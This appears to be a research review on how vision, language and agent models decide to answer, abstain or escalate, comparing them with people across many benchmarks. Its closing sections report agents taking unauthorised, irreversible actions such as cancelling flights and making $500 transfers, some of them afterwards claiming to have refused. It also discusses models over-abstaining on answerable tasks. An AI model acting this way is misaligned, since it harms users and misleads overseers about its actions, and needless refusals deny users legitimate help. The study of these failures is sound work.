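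When the object was almost completely hidden and the right response was "Cannot determine", GPT-5.4 chose it 21% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. Gemini 3 Flash chose it 51% of the time. GPT-4o chose it most often, 64% of the time, but got only 44% of the answerable questions right, the lowest score of the eight models. The models were good at identifying whether the object was visible, so most of them seem to have detected that it was hidden without inferring that they should abstain.

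A more cautious prompt told the models to check first whether the object was visible and the viewpoint reliable. With this prompt, GPT-5-mini's score on unanswerable questions rose from 8% to 30%, while its score on answerable ones fell from 66% to 55%. The average of the two rose by about five points, but much of the change came from the model abstaining more often in general.

Experiments on current models have so far measured abilities related to abstention, not abstention itself. Vankadaru and DuTell found that GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also rely less on an image as it gets blurrier or noisier. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) showed models a few examples of images damaged by blur, noise, compression or hidden parts, and asked how accurate they would be on 100 more. They compared each model's predicted loss of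 accuracy with its actual loss, using the average loss of the other open models as a baseline prediction. The predictions of GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were 2 and 3 percentage points further off than the baseline, compared with 15 points for the average open model.

Most of the open models in that study overestimated how much blur would reduce their accuracy, often predicting zero where they could still guess. Fauzan and Surya's small models did the opposite, staying confident after their accuracy had collapsed. The two studies tested mostly different models, but one model could well have both faults, because predicting failure in general is a different task from recognising it in a particular image. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted their accuracy better, which is a reason to expect that they would also abstain more sensibly than the small models, but GPT-5.2 shows that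 a capable model may still answer when it can't see.

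## People and models given the same imperfect evidence

An experimenter has to give a person and a model the same evidence to find out which defers earlier. Few researchers have done this, and in most of their studies the human figure measures something other than how often people chose to defer.

### Replaced video, sound and text

The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* covers 27 subjects, such as a barking dog or someone playing the guitar. For each one, a model receives a video, a sound recording and a written description. To answer a question, it has to recognise the subject and know a fact about it, such as how many strings a guitar has. It chooses from four answers and an option to abstain. The researchers replaced none, one, two or all three of the sources with material about something else. They applied all eight combinations to 255 questions, once with real recordings and once with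 mostly AI-generated ones, which gave 4,080 items. These are some of the abstention rates for the AI-generated version:

| Sources replaced | Human target | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4 | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.0, reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 5.9% | 2.4% | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 5.5% | 14.5% | 4.6% | 18.2% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 20.0% | 31.4% | 10.1% | 43.8% | 24.2% |
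| 3 | 97.6% | 59.6% | 70.2% | 18.4% | 81.4% | 50.8% |

Two annotators set the "human target" by following a rule. They identified what each source showed, used an answer key to look up which option it supported, and recorded the option with the most support, or abstention if no option was ahead. A third annotator settled disagreements. The annotators didn't need to know any of the facts. Their figures show where someone applying this rule carefully would abstain, which may not be where people would abstain if they decided for themselves, as the volunteers did in the experiments on hard-to-classify tones.

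The target for two replaced sources also depends on the multiple-choice format. In that condition, the three sources usually show three different things, and there is no way to tell from the sources alone which one is intact. Presumably the list of answers makes it possible to tell, because usually only the intact source matches an answer on it. When the researchers removed the list for two of the models, accuracy with two sources replaced fell from about 66% to about 6%. Without a list, abstaining may well be the sensible response when three sources disagree.

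To score a model, the researchers average the gap between its abstention rate and the human target over the four levels. With Abs(k) for the model's rate when k sources are replaced and Abs\*(k) for the target, the abstention calibration error is

ACE = ¼ Σ |Abs(k) − Abs\*(k)|.

Gemini 2.5's abstention rate missed its target by an average of (1.2 + 5.5 + 18.8 + 38.0)/4, or about 15.9 percentage points, the best result of the ten models tested. Phi-4, at 23.8, did hardly better than a model that never abstained, which would score 24.7. All ten models abstained too often with two sources replaced and too rarely with three. With two replaced, the paper's table gives Gemini 2.5 an abstention rate of 20.0% against a target of 1.2%, although the text describes it as abstaining too little.

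GPT-4o-mini shows that a model can match the human target's switch point and still often be wrong about when to abstain. By linear interpolation, both abstention rates pass 50% about halfway between two and three replaced sources. But the target rises from 1% to 98% over that interval, while GPT-4o-mini's rate rises only from 31% to 70%. With two sources replaced, the model abstains on many items it should answer, and with three it still answers many on which it should abstain.

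Step-by-step reasoning reduced Gemini 2.0's abstention from 81.4% to 50.8% when all three sources had been replaced. Its ACE still improved slightly, from 21.1 to 19.5, because the model also abstained less when it should have answered. ACE weights both kinds of error equally, so it can improve even if the model becomes more dangerous to rely on.

Signal detection theory describes this change better. If we treat items with two replaced sources as answerable and those with three as unanswerable, reasoning moved Gemini 2.0's criterion (c) from +0.37 to −0.34 and lowered its sensitivity (d′) from 1.05 to 0.72. So reasoning mainly shifted the model from a bias towards deferring to a bias towards answering. Across the ten models, when all three sources were replaced, reasoning reduced abstention in six and increased it in four. In six of the eight models whose confidence the researchers could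 measure, it also raised average confidence to 98% or more, however many sources were replaced.

### Gathering evidence and drawing conclusions from it

Most tests combine the ability to choose what evidence to gather (sampling) with the ability to draw a conclusion from it (inference). Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. Their game has four buttons. One shows red 90% of the time and green 10%, while the other three show each colour half the time. The player gets 2 to 15 presses, with some buttons unavailable at each press, and must then name the biased button. A right answer earns 100 points and a wrong one loses 100.

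Bayes' rule gives the exact chance that each button is the biased one. Each red from a button multiplies the evidence that it is biased by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each green multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. In one game, button A showed three reds and one green, which gives 1.8³ × 0.2 = 1.17. Button C showed five reds and two greens, which gives 1.8⁵ × 0.2² = 0.76. The other two buttons each showed one red and one green, for 0.36 each. A therefore had a 44% chance of being the biased button, and C had a 29% chance. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used little reasoning, it mentioned only two reds from C and answered C. With more reasoning, it counted the results for every button and correctly answered A.

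The best sampling strategy in this game is to press whichever available button is currently most likely to be biased. A player who does this and then infers perfectly wins 68% of games on average. Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often each player would have won if they had made the same presses but inferred perfectly. The sampling loss is 68% minus this rate, and the inference loss is this rate minus the player's actual success rate.

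| | Best possible | Own presses, perfect inference | Actual | Sampling loss | Inference loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 people | 68% | 66.5% | 60.8% | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| 8 models with extended reasoning (average) | 68% | 62.9% | 60.0% | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

People and models were almost equally successful, but people lost most of their points in inference, while models lost most of theirs in sampling. Extended reasoning accounts for much of the models' strength at inference, reducing their inference loss by 10.9 points on average and their sampling loss by only 3.0. The final question suits written reasoning because all the outcomes are in the prompt and the model only has to count and compare them.

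The reason the models sampled worse is less clear. They did not lack computing effort, since gpt-oss-20b used about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning on sampling rounds and 2,000 to 5,000 on the final answer. GPT-5 with extended reasoning seems to have had the relevant information but not used it fully. After 15 rounds, the button it chose as its final answer had an 80% chance of being the biased one on average, compared with 61% for the button it was pressing. Guiomar and colleagues fitted a behavioural model that links sampling loss mainly to overweighting early or recent outcomes, but this is a correlation across models. Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning was an exception, with a sampling loss of 2.8 points, not significantly different from people's.

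The game fixes the number of presses, so nobody could stop early, ask for another press or decline to answer. It therefore can't show when people or models switch from answering to deferring. The results suggest that a model may gain less than a person from deferring to collect more evidence, because the model chooses less useful evidence. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) describes a set of tests that includes a more relevant task. This task records how many samples a participant takes before deciding, at three levels of difficulty.

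### Pronouns that could mean either person

For *AmbiCoref*, Yuan, Malaviya and Yatskar (2023) wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in a verb or phrase. In "Emily told Jessica that she saw Brian", most readers take "she" to be Emily. If "bored" replaces "saw", "she" could be either woman. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged who the pronoun referred to. They could say it was definitely or probably one of the two people, or call the sentence ambiguous. Each sentence received three judgments.

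*CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) compared these judgments with the answers of three language models. It measured how often people and models gave the intended answer to clear sentences and how often they held back on ambiguous ones. Most of the model prompts allowed only a name or the word "Ambiguous" as an answer. The table averages the two rates and also counts the human answers a second way.

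| Who answered | Right on clear sentences | Held back on ambiguous ones | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, as the study counts them | 76.8% | 78.5% | 77.6% |
| People, if "probably" always counts as holding back | 50.9% | 78.5% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o, no mention of ambiguity | 87.7% | 22.9% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o, told to say "Ambiguous" if the question is | 41.9% | 83.4% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4o, told to consider whether there is enough context | 37.3% | 89.7% | 63.5% |
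| GPT-4o, asked whether the ambiguity can be resolved | 5.2% | 99.6% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no mention of ambiguity | 90.3% | 3.7% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told to think step by step about ambiguity | 42.9% | 75.2% | 59.0% |
| o3, told to consider whether there is enough context | 36.0% | 84.5% | 60.3% |

Changing the wording of the prompt took GPT-4o from answering most questions to answering almost none, much as a change in its criterion for answering would. No prompt let a model do well on both kinds of sentence. Shore and colleagues conclude that people balance the two tasks well, while models do better on one only by doing worse on the other.

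However, the scoring favours people. A person who answers "probably Emily" gets credit for a correct answer if the sentence is clear and for noticing the ambiguity if it is ambiguous. A model has to choose between "Emily" and "Ambiguous", so it cannot get credit both ways. If "probably" always counts as holding back, the human average falls to 64.7%, about one point above GPT-4o's best result. We don't know which of the models' two options the people who said "probably" would have chosen.

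A fairer comparison in the same study gave models the same original instructions and five-point scale as people. GPT-4o then got 79.5% of the clear sentences right, counting "probably" as an answer, which was about as good as people did. But when a sentence was ambiguous, people shifted strongly towards "mostly ambiguous", while GPT-4o shifted only slightly. So people do seem better at noticing ambiguity, at least compared with a model from 2024, although the headline figures probably exaggerate the difference.

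*RAcQUEt* (2024) found a similar gap when people and models answered questions that could refer to several things in an image. People acknowledged the ambiguity in 91% of their answers, by describing more than one of the things or asking which was meant, while GPT-4o did so in 43.3%. All the questions were meant to be ambiguous, so always acknowledging ambiguity would have scored 100%. *AmbiSteer* (2026) avoids this problem by including clear questions that should get a direct answer. It uses a classifier to predict whether a question is ambiguous and adjusts the model's internal activations accordingly. This raised the average share of questions that three models handled appropriately from 59.0% to 77.0%.

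### Quiz players deciding when to buzz

The closest thing to measured deferral curves for both people and models comes from quiz competitions. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) used 243 questions whose clues start hard and get easier. A team can buzz in at any point, gaining 10 points for a right answer and losing 5 for a wrong one. Waiting is a form of deferring, and each new clue improves the information, as in the fingerprint test that revealed a print piece by piece. Seventeen teams of experienced players competed against each other and against GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B.

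When a team should buzz depends on how many points it expects to gain by waiting. If that number is w, the team should buzz when its probability of being right, p, satisfies 10p − 5(1 − p) > w, or p > (5 + w)/15. If the opponents are about to answer and w is 0, the threshold is 0.33. If they are slow and w is 5, it is 0.67. Two teams playing under the same scoring rules can therefore have different thresholds without either being reckless.

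GPT-4 and GPT-4o buzzed with wrong answers much more often than the human teams did, especially early in a question. The models might simply have known less, so Sung and colleagues also surveyed 15 players, who gave a guess after each clue and said whether they would buzz. On most questions, people would buzz more than 50% of the time when their guess was right, while models would buzz less than 45% of the time. People were also usually less likely than models to buzz when their guess was wrong. Being more or less willing to buzz overall cannot explain both differences, because it would move both rates in the same direction. People seem to have been better at telling their right guesses from their wrong ones.

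This only partly corrects for ability, because two agents can both be right when one is nearly certain and the other has made a lucky guess, and only the first should buzz. The survey's players also had no opponent and nothing to lose. GPT-4o slightly outperformed people in every subject on another measure in the same paper, the ratio of right to wrong buzzes.

When the models buzzed also depended partly on the researchers, who gave each model a confidence threshold that would have worked well against average players on older, easier questions. The question writers could see GPT-3.5's guesses as they wrote, and their instructions encouraged clues that made the model confident in a wrong answer. A test built this way tends to make similar models look overconfident.

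*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes later tournaments in which 23 experienced players had AI teammates. People were wrong on 20.0% of their buzzes and the AI teammates on 29.4%. These error rates are not enough to tell whether the AI systems had a lower threshold for buzzing than people or were more overconfident. Competitors had built the 16 systems from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the systems' willingness to buzz was again partly a human design choice. Teams could mute a teammate whose buzzes were losing them points, and the researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than if they had left their teammates active throughout.

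### What a fair comparison needs

To compare fairly when people and models defer, a study must give both the same evidence, payoffs and response options, and correct for differences in ability. None of these studies does all four.

| Study | Same evidence | Same payoffs | Same response options | Correction for ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* | yes, but annotators also had an answer key | none set | no, annotators applied a rule | no |
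| Guiomar and colleagues | same game, different interface | yes | yes, but no option to defer | measures ability only |
| Shore and colleagues | yes | none set | with one prompt only | no |
| Sung and colleagues | yes, but written to mislead a model | same points, different opponents | yes, but researchers set the models' thresholds | partly |
| Gor and colleagues | yes | same points | yes, but developers shaped when the AI systems buzzed | no |

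Giving people and models the same evidence takes more than showing them the same file. *CogGym* (2026), a collection of psychology experiments for comparing people with models, gives models the instructions, stimuli and response options that people received. Its researchers also repeat the human experiments and exclude any experiment whose results prove unreliable. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, requires any human comparison to state the time and resources participants had. It also notes that incentives can substantially change how well people do. Someone who is tired or poorly paid may choose "I cannot tell" to finish sooner, which would look like caution.

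Merely offering a response option changes what models do. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), researchers collected questions on which models chose "Unknown" and asked them again without that option. The models were then right about 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The paper calls this abstention a bias, but a model that expects to be right 66% of the time does better to abstain whenever R is above about 3, and the models had no way to know R unless the prompt stated it. A person would also have to guess R, and might guess differently.

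Correcting for ability is the hardest condition to meet. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites the psychologist Chaz Firestone's distinction between performance (what a participant does in a test) and competence (what it is able to do). In a deferral study, an experimenter can separate the two by asking every question with and without an option to defer, as Hao and Floresca did with medical images. The forced answers show how accurate the person and the model are at the point where each switches from answering to deferring.

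The result will also depend on which people and models are tested. In the button game, individual success rates ranged from about 37% to 77%. In the quiz competitions, the strongest teams clearly beat the best models, but not all teams did. Recent models differ even more in how often they defer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained on 36.1% to 48.5% of questions, and the highest rate for any model was 63.0%. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average. A researcher could therefore make models appear more or less likely to defer than people just by choosing which model to test.

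No published experiment seems to have measured deferral curves for people and models on the same gradually degraded images while meeting all four conditions. The fog test by Fauzan and Surya would need few changes to do so. Researchers would have to show the photographs to people, and give people and models the same scoring rule for right, wrong and deferred answers and the same wording for the option to defer.

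## How models turn confidence into a decision, and whether the threshold can be set

Two models that are equally confident in an answer can differ in whether they give it or abstain. Kumaran and colleagues explain such differences with a two-stage account that psychologists first developed for people and animals. The model forms a level of confidence in its best answer, then compares it with a threshold to decide whether to answer or abstain. If this is right, developers could improve a model's confidence and its threshold separately. They might even be able to set the threshold by stating it in the prompt.

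### Confidence before the option to abstain

Kumaran and colleagues first had GPT-4o answer 1,000 factual questions with four options each and no way to abstain. This gave them a measure of its confidence in each answer that the option to abstain could not have influenced. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right.

They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. With ten extra points of confidence in the first round, it was about 12 points less likely to abstain on a question. The researchers also tried to predict abstention from how hard each question was in general, how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text, and the question's topic and wording. Confidence had about ten times as strong an effect as any of these.

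GPT-4o's 77% threshold corresponds to an R of about 4, but it is not a fixed trait of the model. The prompt urged caution and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. On the same test, abstention ranged from 27% to 82% across the four models the researchers analysed. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

GPT-4o's decisions also used only part of the information in its confidence. It was right on 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer, about five points more than when it had to answer everything. By a rough calculation, if it had used a strict confidence cut-off with the same abstention rate, over 90% of its answers would have been right. Some of that gap may come from changes in its answers rather than its decisions to abstain, because adding the fifth option changed which of the four real answers the model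 favoured on 18% of questions. GPT-4o abstained about 2.5 times for each error it avoided, so abstaining helped only if R was above 2.5.

### Changing confidence from the inside

A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't prove that one causes the other, so Kumaran and colleagues edited the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They selected 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and 25 on which its preference was slight. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy.

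The researchers subtracted the average activations for the low-confidence group from those for the high-confidence group to get a direction that should represent confidence. They then added this direction to Gemma's activations, or subtracted it, while Gemma worked on 500 other questions. The strongest change was only about 6% of the size of the activations.

| Change to the activations | Abstained | Right, of the questions it answered |
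|---|---|---|
| Strongest push towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| Strongest push towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

Without the intervention, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. This experiment changed whether Gemma answered, while the probes in the medical model MedGemma could only predict whether that model would. The intervention changed the abstention rate by almost 60 percentage points, but accuracy on the answered questions by less than six. It gave Gemma no new information about the questions, so the push towards high confidence acted like overconfidence and lowered the model's effective threshold for answering.

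The researchers then tested whether steering had changed Gemma's confidence or the way it used that confidence. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each of several paths. They attributed 67.1% of steering's effect to confidence moving from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision.

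This result is weaker evidence for the two-stage account than it seems. The measure of shifted confidence includes the probability of the abstention option, and Gemma always chose its most probable option. It therefore abstained exactly when the abstention option was more probable than every real answer, so the supposed cause is nearly the same as the decision. The direction may also partly represent willingness to abstain, because the researchers built it by contrasting strong and weak preferences for answering over abstaining. The experiment does show that a small internal change can greatly alter how often a model abstains.

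### Two imperfect measures of confidence

Kumaran and colleagues also showed each model its own earlier answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the output probabilities did, and the two measures correlated only weakly, at about 0.3 to 0.4. Yet in all four models, the ratings still helped predict abstention after the researchers controlled for the output probabilities.

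The decision therefore seems to depend on more information than either measure captures. In Gemma, activations just before the answer accounted for 58% of the variation in output-based confidence and 39% of the variation in the ratings. But the same activations were poor at predicting whether the answer was right, with a discrimination score of 0.59, where chance is 0.5. Gemma would therefore defer on many of the wrong questions under any threshold, and adjusting the threshold alone would do little to fix this.

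### Stating the threshold

Finally, Kumaran and colleagues put a confidence threshold in the prompt, varying it from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They told the models to estimate silently how likely their answer was to be right, to give the answer if the estimate was above the threshold, and otherwise to ask an all-knowing model for advice.

GPT-4o asked for advice more often as the threshold rose, but it didn't apply the number as stated. In the fitted model, the stated threshold at which it abstained half of the time was about 1.8 times its confidence minus 98 points:

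| GPT-4o's confidence | Stated threshold at which it abstains half of the time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 80% | 46% |
| 100% | 82% |

The two columns would match for a model that followed the instruction exactly. GPT-4o was much too cautious, especially when its confidence was low. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when the stated threshold was 10%. With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so a model following that instruction should never have abstained.

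Other models had different faults. DeepSeek gave about equal weight to its own confidence and the stated threshold, while Gemma gave its confidence too little weight. With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. So Gemma can respond to a stated threshold, but a user writing an ordinary instruction may not find a wording that works.

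### Thresholds for escalating to a human

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's escalation experiment separated the two stages more directly by supplying the accuracy in the prompt. The models predicted whether hotel guests would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would find a comment toxic, and which of two films somebody would prefer. Each case included a sentence about accuracy, for example that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700.

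The researchers estimated each threshold by fitting a straight line to the model's escalation rates. The last column gives the R for which that threshold would be right.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half of the time | Implied R |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | about 55% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
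| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

Size does not predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model is far more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini is far less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. Since the prompt didn't mention the consequences of errors or escalation, none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that upgraded from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini would get a system that treats errors as about one-fifth as serious, and accuracy tests would not reveal this. The thresholds are approximate because some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

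DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the sentence about accuracy, so that models had to rely on their own judgment. If a model then escalated as often as it had when told that a prediction was 90% reliable, they inferred that it estimated its own reliability at 90%. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97% across models, while average accuracy ranged only from 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated, with an average self-estimate of 80% and an accuracy of 78%. But its self-estimates were as much as 38 points too low on some loan decisions and as much as 27 points too high on some toxic comments. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate and was still among the most cautious models, so overconfidence does not necessarily make a model escalate too little.

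### Reasoning about costs

The researchers next told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% confidence the right threshold for acting. They measured how often each model made the better choice between acting and escalating, with and without extra reasoning.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No additions | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
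| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither stating the costs nor adding reasoning helped Qwen3.5-9B much by itself. When it reasoned without knowing the costs, its predictions improved but it also escalated less, so its choices were no better overall. Together, the two improved its choices by almost 17 points. GPT-5-mini could use the stated costs even with minimal reasoning, and it also did best with both. The results with reasoning are less certain because they come from 50 cases per condition instead of 250.

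DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the decision. Each example took the accuracy from the sentence, multiplied the error rate by R and compared the result with 1. For instance, an accuracy of 80% and an R of 4 give 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the model should act. The trained model made only one error, on a case where acting and escalating were equally good. It made no errors on the film task, which the researchers had left out of the training.

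Without the sentence about accuracy, the trained model made up an accuracy figure, and its choices were right only about 84% of the time. The training had taught it to apply a threshold but not to estimate its chance of being right. Even 84% may overstate the model's ability, because at some cost ratios it can choose correctly while knowing little about the case. At R = 50, for example, the model should escalate unless its prediction is at least 98% reliable, so escalating without looking at the evidence would usually be right.

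### Abstaining is not obeying

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tests whether a model follows a stated threshold when it has to estimate for itself how likely its answer is to be right, as it must with ordinary questions. The prompt sets a threshold t and a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. The model should therefore answer only when its probability of being right, p, is above t.

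To apply a threshold t, a model needs to treat abstaining as an available reply, have a usable estimate of p, and compare that estimate with t. A high abstention rate is evidence only that the model meets the first requirement. To separate the requirements, the study varied the threshold and whether the prompt ended with the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." It used 500 factual questions to test 12 versions of four open models, taken from three stages of training. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters.

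| Stated threshold | R | Abstained without the extra line | Abstained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 4% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 24% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 20% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 19% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should also have raised abstention, but it made almost no difference with the line and slightly lowered abstention without it. The increase to 91% therefore doesn't show that the models had begun to follow the scoring rule.

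Other changes in wording also affected abstention more than the threshold value did. At a threshold of 0.75, abstention without the extra line ranged from 10% to 35% when the prompt paraphrased the rule or expressed it as penalty points. When the prompt gave no threshold and only permitted the models to say "I don't know", abstention was 55%.

A model that is less than 50% confident on nearly every question should abstain on nearly all of them at all three thresholds, so a flat abstention rate doesn't by itself show that a model is ignoring the threshold. With the extra line, OLMo 3, one of the four models, behaved as if its confidence was below 50% on 483 of the 500 questions. When forced to answer those questions, it got 32% right, so low confidence was partly justified. But after calibration, the 12 versions' own judgments of whether their answers were true would have justified answering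 an average of 46% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5.

A stricter check compares a model's responses to the same question at different thresholds. If its confidence in its answer stays the same, the model should never abstain at one threshold but answer at a higher one. Without the extra line, the 12 versions broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one version did so on 40.1%. The experiment cannot rule out that the stated threshold changed the models' confidence in their answers.

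The models might have failed because they did not know the probability that their answers were correct, so another test supplied it. The prompt showed a model its own answer and that probability, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a measure where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. They averaged 0.182 when the prompt described an unspecified quiz question instead of a real one. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 with real questions and supplied probabilities. But when these two models had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 percentage points.

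This seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that stated thresholds changed abstention, but most of their models were much larger. The paper also cites tests by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than a model that always abstains. Larger models seem to respond to the stated threshold, though not accurately enough to benefit from it.

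### Setting the threshold outside the model, or by training

A developer can avoid relying on the model to apply the threshold. The model answers every question and then judges whether its answer is true. Software converts that judgment into a probability, using questions with known answers, and withholds the answer if the probability is below the threshold. On the same 500 questions, this gave the following averages:

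| Threshold | Questions answered | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% |

Raising the threshold can never make this system answer more questions, but the system can still choose badly which ones to answer. The researcher calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another that included obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, it answered 29% of the second set and scored worse than if it had abstained on every question. A developer would therefore need to calibrate it on labelled questions that resemble those users will ask.

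Training OLMo 3 to follow a confidence threshold gave unstable results. The researcher trained the model to answer or abstain correctly at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at other thresholds too. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but this rose to over 93% when the researcher added an instruction to keep the reply to a few words.

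After training at four thresholds, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, with 64% answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when told to be brief, it again answered nearly everything. The escalation training in *Act or Escalate?* transferred much better to new prompts, perhaps because that model wrote out its calculation and had an accuracy figure to start from.

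### When agents should stop

AI agents that use software tools must repeatedly decide whether to continue, often before they have all the relevant facts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tool-use tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail. In one pair, the agent has to confirm that a legal document is the approved 2024 version before summarising it. In the task where it should defer, the file is labelled 2024 but the official register lists 2025.

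Each pair has one task the agent should carry out and one on which it should defer, by refusing or by asking the user. The agent passes only if it does both. Always acting or always refusing scores zero, and acting at random scores at most 25%. The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, passed 59.5% and 59.4% of pairs. On average, the 17 models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but correctly deferred on only 59.1% of the rest. They did best when a necessary tool was missing, passing 67% of those pairs, and worst when the evidence conflicted, passing 28%.

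Models with nearly equal overall scores can have different response biases. The last two columns of this table give sensitivity and criterion, calculated from the two success rates with the earlier formulas.

| Model | Acted when it should | Deferred when it should | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 1.7 | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 1.5 | 0.0 |

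Gemini 3.1 Pro leans towards acting, while Claude Opus 4.7 leans very little either way. These values are approximate because an agent may fail to complete a task through lack of skill rather than by deferring.

Liu and colleagues found that success at deferring and success at carrying out tasks often moved in opposite directions between model generations. The newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at carrying out tasks but worse at deferring, which looks more like a shift of criterion towards acting than a gain in sensitivity. From DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro, the share of pairs passed fell from 41.4% to 36.9%, and on irreversible actions with serious consequences it fell from 29.4% to 6.7%. From Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro, correct deferral rose by 22 points while success on tasks the model should carry out hardly changed. This is mainly an improvement in sensitivity, although Flash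 is also the smaller kind of model. In the Claude family, correct deferral rose by 13 points.

The agents also seemed to take little account of how much harm an error would do. When they should have deferred, their final messages amounted to a refusal in 63.0% of tasks that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 62.0% of tasks that only required a report. Actions that are hard to undo usually have a higher R, so a well-adjusted agent should defer on them more readily. Some wrong reports are just as harmful, but that is unlikely to explain why the two rates are so close.

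### Abstaining after the damage

An agent can recognise that it should defer and still do so too late. In one task, a user asked the agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before they mentioned the contradiction, leaving the user with no booking.

Liu and colleagues call this "post-hoc abstention". To detect it, they checked the record of the agent's tool use as well as its final message. The tasks on which agents should have deferred ended in four ways:

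| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Took no harmful action and said why it had stopped | 59.9% |
| Took no harmful action but did not explain | 17.8% |
| Carried on without objecting | 19.7% |
| Acted, then claimed to have refused or objected | 2.6% |

The last outcome was rare overall, but on tasks that would change something, it occurred in 10.1% of GPT-5.1's runs and 8.6% of GPT-5.2's. These two models made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that they lacked the tool to verify them. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 and failed only because the simulated account did not have enough money.

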